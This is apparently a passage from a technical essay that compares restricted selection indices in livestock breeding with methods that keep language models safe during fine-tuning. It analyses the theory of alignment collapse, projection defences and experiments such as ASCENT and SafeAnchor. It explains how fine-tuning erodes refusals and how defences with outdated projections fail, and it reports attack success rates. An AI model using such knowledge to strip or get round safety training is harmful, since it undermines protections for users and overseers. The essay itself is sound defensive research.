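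Holding Y constant was harder because both B and D affect it, and it worked only when the two genes started at the same frequency. If the frequencies are 0.2 for B and 0.5 for D, b is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.25), or 0.39, so a copy of B adds 0.61 to the index and a copy of D subtracts 0.39. Each frequency changes roughly in proportion to p(1 − p) times the gene's effect on the index. For B this is 0.16 × 0.61 = 0.098, and for D it is −0.25 × 0.39 = −0.098. The two changes cancel in Y, as intended.

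By the time B has risen to 0.3 and D has fallen to 0.4, the products are 0.128 and −0.094, and Y starts to rise. Eventually every animal has two copies of B and none of D. The increase in B has then raised both traits by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the loss of D has lowered Y by 1.0, so Y has risen by 0.6 overall. This matches the published gains after ten generations with 20% selected, which were 1.60 in X and 0.60 in Y, the trait that was meant to stay fixed.

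Mortimer and James suggested re-estimating the parameters every generation but did not simulate it. With re-estimation, by the same approximate rule, B would rise as fast as D fell until D disappeared. X would gain 1.0 and Y would not change. An index that keeps the original parameters gains more in X only because it lets Y rise.

They conclude that, in general, a fixed index can hold a trait constant over many generations only if a single gene affects it, which is true of few traits that breeders care about. But the restriction fails unrealistically fast in their model, because each gene has a very large effect. If 1,000 genes of equal effect, all at a frequency of 0.5, give a trait a heritability of 0.4, selecting the top 20% on that trait changes each frequency by about 0.01 per generation. After ten generations, the genes' contribution to the variance has fallen by only about 4%. With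 ten genes, the frequencies would change ten times as fast.

An experiment with mice suggests that the failure can still come quickly. In 1977, Eisen reported ten generations of selection for more or less weight gain after weaning, intended to keep feed intake constant. According to Mortimer and James, the responses matched expectations for four generations. After that, feed intake tended to rise in the line selected for more growth and fall in the other. Changing covariances could explain this pattern, but so could an error in the first estimate whose effect was initially too small to notice. The experiment also had no replicate lines to help rule out chance.

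### The theory of alignment collapse

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning has a similar problem. Even if the task gradient starts at right angles to every direction that matters for safety, it can turn towards those directions as the weights change. They prove a result about this under three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

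- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The Fisher information for safe behaviour has a few large eigenvalues, all at least λ, and the others add up to almost nothing. Small movements along those few directions therefore do most of the damage.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The task gradient has almost no component along the sensitive directions at the start.
- **Curvature coupling.** As training moves the weights, the task gradient turns towards the sensitive directions at a rate of at least γ.

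If g is the task gradient at the start and H is the matrix of the task loss's curvature, the weights after a short training time t have changed by

−tg + ½t²Hg + …

The first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions, but the second does, so movement in those directions grows in proportion to t². This is the quadratic drift. Near a minimum, the safety loss grows with the square of that movement, and therefore in proportion to t⁴, which Springer and colleagues call the quartic law.

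An example with two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, shows the effect. Let the task loss be −x − γxy and the safety loss be ½λy². The task gradient is (−1, 0) at the start, so training at first changes only x. But a larger x makes it useful to increase y as well. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, x grows at the rate 1 + γy and y at the rate γx. For small t this gives

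x ≈ t, y ≈ γt²/2, safety loss ≈ λγ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so about 94% of it comes in the second half of training. This could make a gradual process look like a sudden failure. The damage still starts more slowly than it would in a direct conflict. If the task gradient had a component along y from the start, the safety loss would grow in proportion to t², which is larger than t⁴ when t is small.

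The proof of the quartic law has a gap. It treats the safety loss as a quadratic function and subtracts an error of up to order t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error could cancel the predicted damage if the safe region bends. For example, the safety loss ½λ(y − κx²)² is zero along the curve y = κx². At the starting point, it has the same slope and curvature as the quadratic function, so all three conditions still hold. But if κ equals γ/2, the curve bends almost the same way as the training path, and the t⁴ term disappears. An appendix that allows the sensitive directions to rotate does require the coupling to be stronger than the rotation, so the three conditions alone don't make the damage inevitable.

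### Does projection prevent the drift?

Springer and colleagues write that existing defences, including null-space projections, "address only the initial snapshot of a fundamentally dynamic problem". However, their theorem describes training without projection, where a gradient that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions can turn later. A projection method removes the unwanted component at every step. In the first example, this keeps y at zero, and the safety loss never rises. The projection needs to be calculated only once, because the sensitive direction is always y.

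A fixed projection fails when the safe region is curved. If the safety loss is ½λ(y − κx²)², the safe region is the curve y = κx², but the projection still blocks movement in y. The weights therefore leave the curve in a straight line, and at a distance t from the origin the safety loss is ½λκ²t⁴. This growth is also quartic, but here it is caused by the curvature of the safe region.

Recalculating the projection helps because the weights can then follow the curve in short straight lines. Compared with a fixed projection, calculating the sensitive direction n times at equal intervals along x divides the final distance from the curve by n and the safety loss by n². The table shows the safety loss at x = 1, with λ = 100 and γ = 0.4.

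| Safe region | No projection | Fixed projection | Direction calculated ten times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight (κ = 0) | 1.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Bends the same way as the training path (κ = 0.2) | 0.003 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| Bends the opposite way (κ = −0.2) | 7.71 | 2.00 | 0.02 |

In the middle row, the fixed projection is much worse than no projection, because it prevents a change in y that would have kept the model safe.

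How much this problem affects a real method depends on what the method holds fixed. SafeGrad recalculates the safety gradient at every step, so a bend can do harm only because each step has a finite size. An exact null-space condition on every trained matrix is safe, at least on the reference prompts, because its permitted set is flat and lies entirely inside the safe region. The example has too few weights for such a set to exist.

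In practice, null-space methods meet the null-space condition only approximately, so an outdated projector could matter. Peng and colleagues calculate their projector once, from the aligned model. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which studies guard models that classify prompts as harmful or harmless, also extracts its safety subspace once and keeps it throughout fine-tuning. The bending example is a reason to check such methods late in training, but it doesn't show how much the safe region bends in a language model.

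### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of their theory. To check low-rank sensitivity, they calculated gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed each module's gradients to 4,096 dimensions and estimated the Fisher information. Its eigenvalues fell off sharply. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

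They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets. For each resulting model they calculated an overlap score, d′Fd, where d is the compressed change in a module's weights and F is its Fisher information before fine-tuning. A high score means training moved the weights along sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score was high for openly harmful data and for bad medical or risky financial advice, and lower for ordinary tasks. It did not clearly flag 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their tendency to break safety, although training on them raised Llama's average harmfulness grade from 1.11 to 3.70 on a 1-to-5 scale.

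With low-rank adapters, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that adapters introduce new dominant directions, which would make the original Fisher information a poor guide. Adapters trained on dialogue summaries or maths problems left Llama's harmfulness grade at 1.10, slightly below where it started. Fine-tuning therefore does not always damage safety, at least at the scale of these tests.

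None of this tests the quartic law. The overlap score uses only the total change at the end of training, so it can't show whether the damage grew as t² or t⁴. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, a measurement they describe as computationally prohibitive, and they did not try a projection method. A direct test would be to save the model at many points during training and measure its safety loss at each one. Repeating the run once with a fixed projection and once with a recalculated one would show whether the protected directions had gone out of date.

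### Where the sensitivity moves

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues measured the Fisher information before and after fine-tuning, but not during it. They used two sets of examples: 100 harmful prompts with refusals, and 100 science questions with correct answers. In the starting model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science. This comparison is better evidence of concentration than the refusal result alone, because both estimates used the same number of examples.

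Safety training had reduced the largest eigenvalues for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then reduced the sensitivity of refusals further in the middle layers, but increased it 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last layer's feed-forward block. For science questions, sensitivity in that matrix rose only 1.2-fold.

Guo and colleagues argue that this sharpening makes refusals fragile, but the damage may have caused the sharpening instead. Gradients are small while the model refuses reliably, and they grow as refusals weaken. In the earlier logistic example, the Fisher information for examples labelled as refusals is (1 − p)², so a fall in the refusal probability p from 90% to 67% would raise it about 11-fold. This effect can't explain why the middle layers became less sensitive, so something more local probably happened too.

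Their other evidence for the importance of the last layer is weaker than it looks. They copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one as it predicted the first token of its answer. Copying the last layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance. But only a normalisation step and the conversion to token scores come after that layer, so copying its output would transfer almost the whole prediction no matter which layers were damaged.

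For projection methods, a change in the size of the sensitivity is less serious than a change in its direction. A projection that blocks the right direction still works if that direction becomes 11 times as sensitive, but it fails if the sensitive direction changes. Guo and colleagues did not report how much the direction changed.

### Recalibrating every 16 steps

In *ASCENT*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also measured the direction. Their method estimates how each weight matrix affects safety by generating answers to 50 harmful prompts, grading them with a judge model, and tracing the grade back to the weights. It keeps the 32 main components of this safety gradient and first uses them to move the weights a set distance in the direction that improves safety. Then, during task training, it shrinks the parts of the update that would reduce safety along those components and leaves helpful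 parts alone.

ASCENT shrinks the harmful part only mildly. Along each component, a harmful part of size c becomes c/(1 + w²), where w² measures that component's importance and the 32 values of w² add up to 1. If one component dominates, the method halves the harmful part along it. If all 32 are equally important, it removes 3%. ASCENT is therefore better described as a penalty combined with safety training than as a restriction that holds safety fixed.

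To decide how often to repeat the estimate, Qi, Wang and colleagues calculated the cosine between old and new safety gradients. After 16 steps it was still above 0.8 in all 16 combinations of model and task, so they recalibrated every 16 steps of an 80-step run. Even at a cosine of 0.8, a step at right angles to the old direction can have up to 60% of its length along the new one, since √(1 − 0.8²) is 0.6.

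The next table shows results for other intervals, averaged over four models and four tasks. The task score combines accuracy on three tasks with a measure of summary quality.

| Steps between recalibrations | Successful attacks | Average task score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5.5% | 78.7 |
| 8 | 5.9% | 79.5 |
| 12 | 6.6% | 80.2 |
| 16 | 7.5% | 80.7 |
| 20 | 9.6% | 80.8 |
| 24 | 11.7% | 80.8 |

More frequent recalibration made the models safer but slightly worse at their tasks. Extending the interval between recalibrations beyond 16 steps brought almost no further gain on the tasks, while attacks succeeded more often.

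A separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct shows what each part contributes. After plain fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 32.2% of the time on average. One initial safety update reduced this to 18.8%, shrinking harmful parts along the original directions reduced it to 12.0%, and recalibrating during training reduced it to 7.8%.

The last improvement could come from more accurate directions or from the extra safety updates, since every recalibration includes one. A control run that repeated the safety updates on the same schedule but left the task training unchanged favours the first explanation. Attacks succeeded 18.6% of the time, hardly less than after a single update. But the extra updates might help more when combined with the shrinking. A cleaner test would repeat the safety updates but keep using the original directions to shrink the task updates.

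*ASCENT* also tested GuardSpace, whose projector never changes. On the Llama model, attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time before fine-tuning, 33.5% after plain fine-tuning and 30.3% after fine-tuning with GuardSpace. GuardSpace may have done poorly because its projector became outdated, but a simpler possible reason is that it had too little safety data. It used the same data as ASCENT, possibly as few as 50 prompts, and needed more than 220 in its own tests.

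The 16-step interval is unlikely to suit other training runs. Qi, Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000025, while Guo and colleagues trained adapters at a rate 80 times higher. At the higher rate, the safety directions would probably change after far fewer steps.

### Updating between tasks

A company may fine-tune the same model several times, so an outdated restriction can do harm for longer. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, and later added finance and science. Their method uses 500 examples of refusals and helpful answers to find the main directions of the Fisher information for an adapter's weights. It then removes most of the task gradient's component along those directions. After each subject, it calculates new directions and merges them with the old ones, keeping those that account for 90% of the variance.

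The safety score in the table averages refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain adapter | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

When Guo, Wu and Yiu kept the original directions throughout, the score after training on code was 80.1, compared with 85.2 when they updated the directions. Even the outdated directions were far better than none, which fits their finding that the protected directions turned only moderately from one subject to the next, with a cosine of at least 0.87.

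SafeAnchor still lost about two points per subject. It penalises drift from earlier behaviour, but it measures that drift from the model at the end of the previous subject, not from the original model. Any safety lost on one subject therefore becomes part of the baseline for the next, which may explain some of the steady decline. The method also retrains on safety examples, but only when refusals fall more than 5% below their original rate.

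Chavan and colleagues found the same problem with general abilities. Recalculating the protected directions every ten steps helped their model learn new subjects but lowered its scores on tests of earlier abilities by about 3 to 5 points. After each recalculation, the method protects the model's current state, including any damage so far. Recalculating from measured behaviour avoids part of this problem, because the reference examples still define what the model should do. But a projection only prevents further change. To recover lost safety, a method also needs a term that pulls the model back, as SafeGrad's KL loss does.

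### Re-estimation in herds and in models

Re-estimating takes developers much less time and effort than it takes breeders. According to the formula in the section on selection experiments, a breeder needs about 2,300 pigs to estimate the genetic correlation between growth and backfat with a standard error of 0.1, and must wait a generation for new animals. SafeAnchor takes about 12 minutes to recalculate its directions after each subject. For three subjects this comes to 37 minutes, or 8% of the total running time.

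| Method | How often | What it takes | Effect of re-estimating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted index | Every generation, as Mortimer and James propose | Records on thousands of animals | In the example with genes B and D, Y stays still instead of rising by 0.6 |
| SafeAnchor | After each subject | About 12 minutes | Safety score of 85.2 instead of 80.1 |
| ASCENT | Every 16 steps | Gradients from 50 prompts, through both the model and a judge | Successful attacks fall from 12.0% to 7.8%, partly through extra safety training |
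| Chavan and colleagues' method | Every 10 steps | Little extra time | Better learning, but 3 to 5 points more forgetting |

The best interval between recalculations also depends on the purpose. OGPSA, which protects capabilities during safety training, preserved factual accuracy only when it recalculated its directions every few steps.

Re-estimating the covariances helps a breeder even if the true values never change. With a fixed index, an error in the first estimate shifts the restricted trait in the same direction every generation. In the earlier pig example, assuming a correlation 0.1 too low raised backfat by 0.57 standard deviations over ten generations. If the breeder instead makes an independent estimate each generation, with a standard error of 0.1, the errors partly cancel, and backfat typically changes by about 0.18 standard deviations over the same period.

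A developer who recalculates from the same harmful prompts gets only part of this benefit. The new directions fit the current model, but they miss the same kinds of request as before. Drawing different prompts each time would let some of those errors cancel too, provided the prompts come from a collection that covers the requests users will make.
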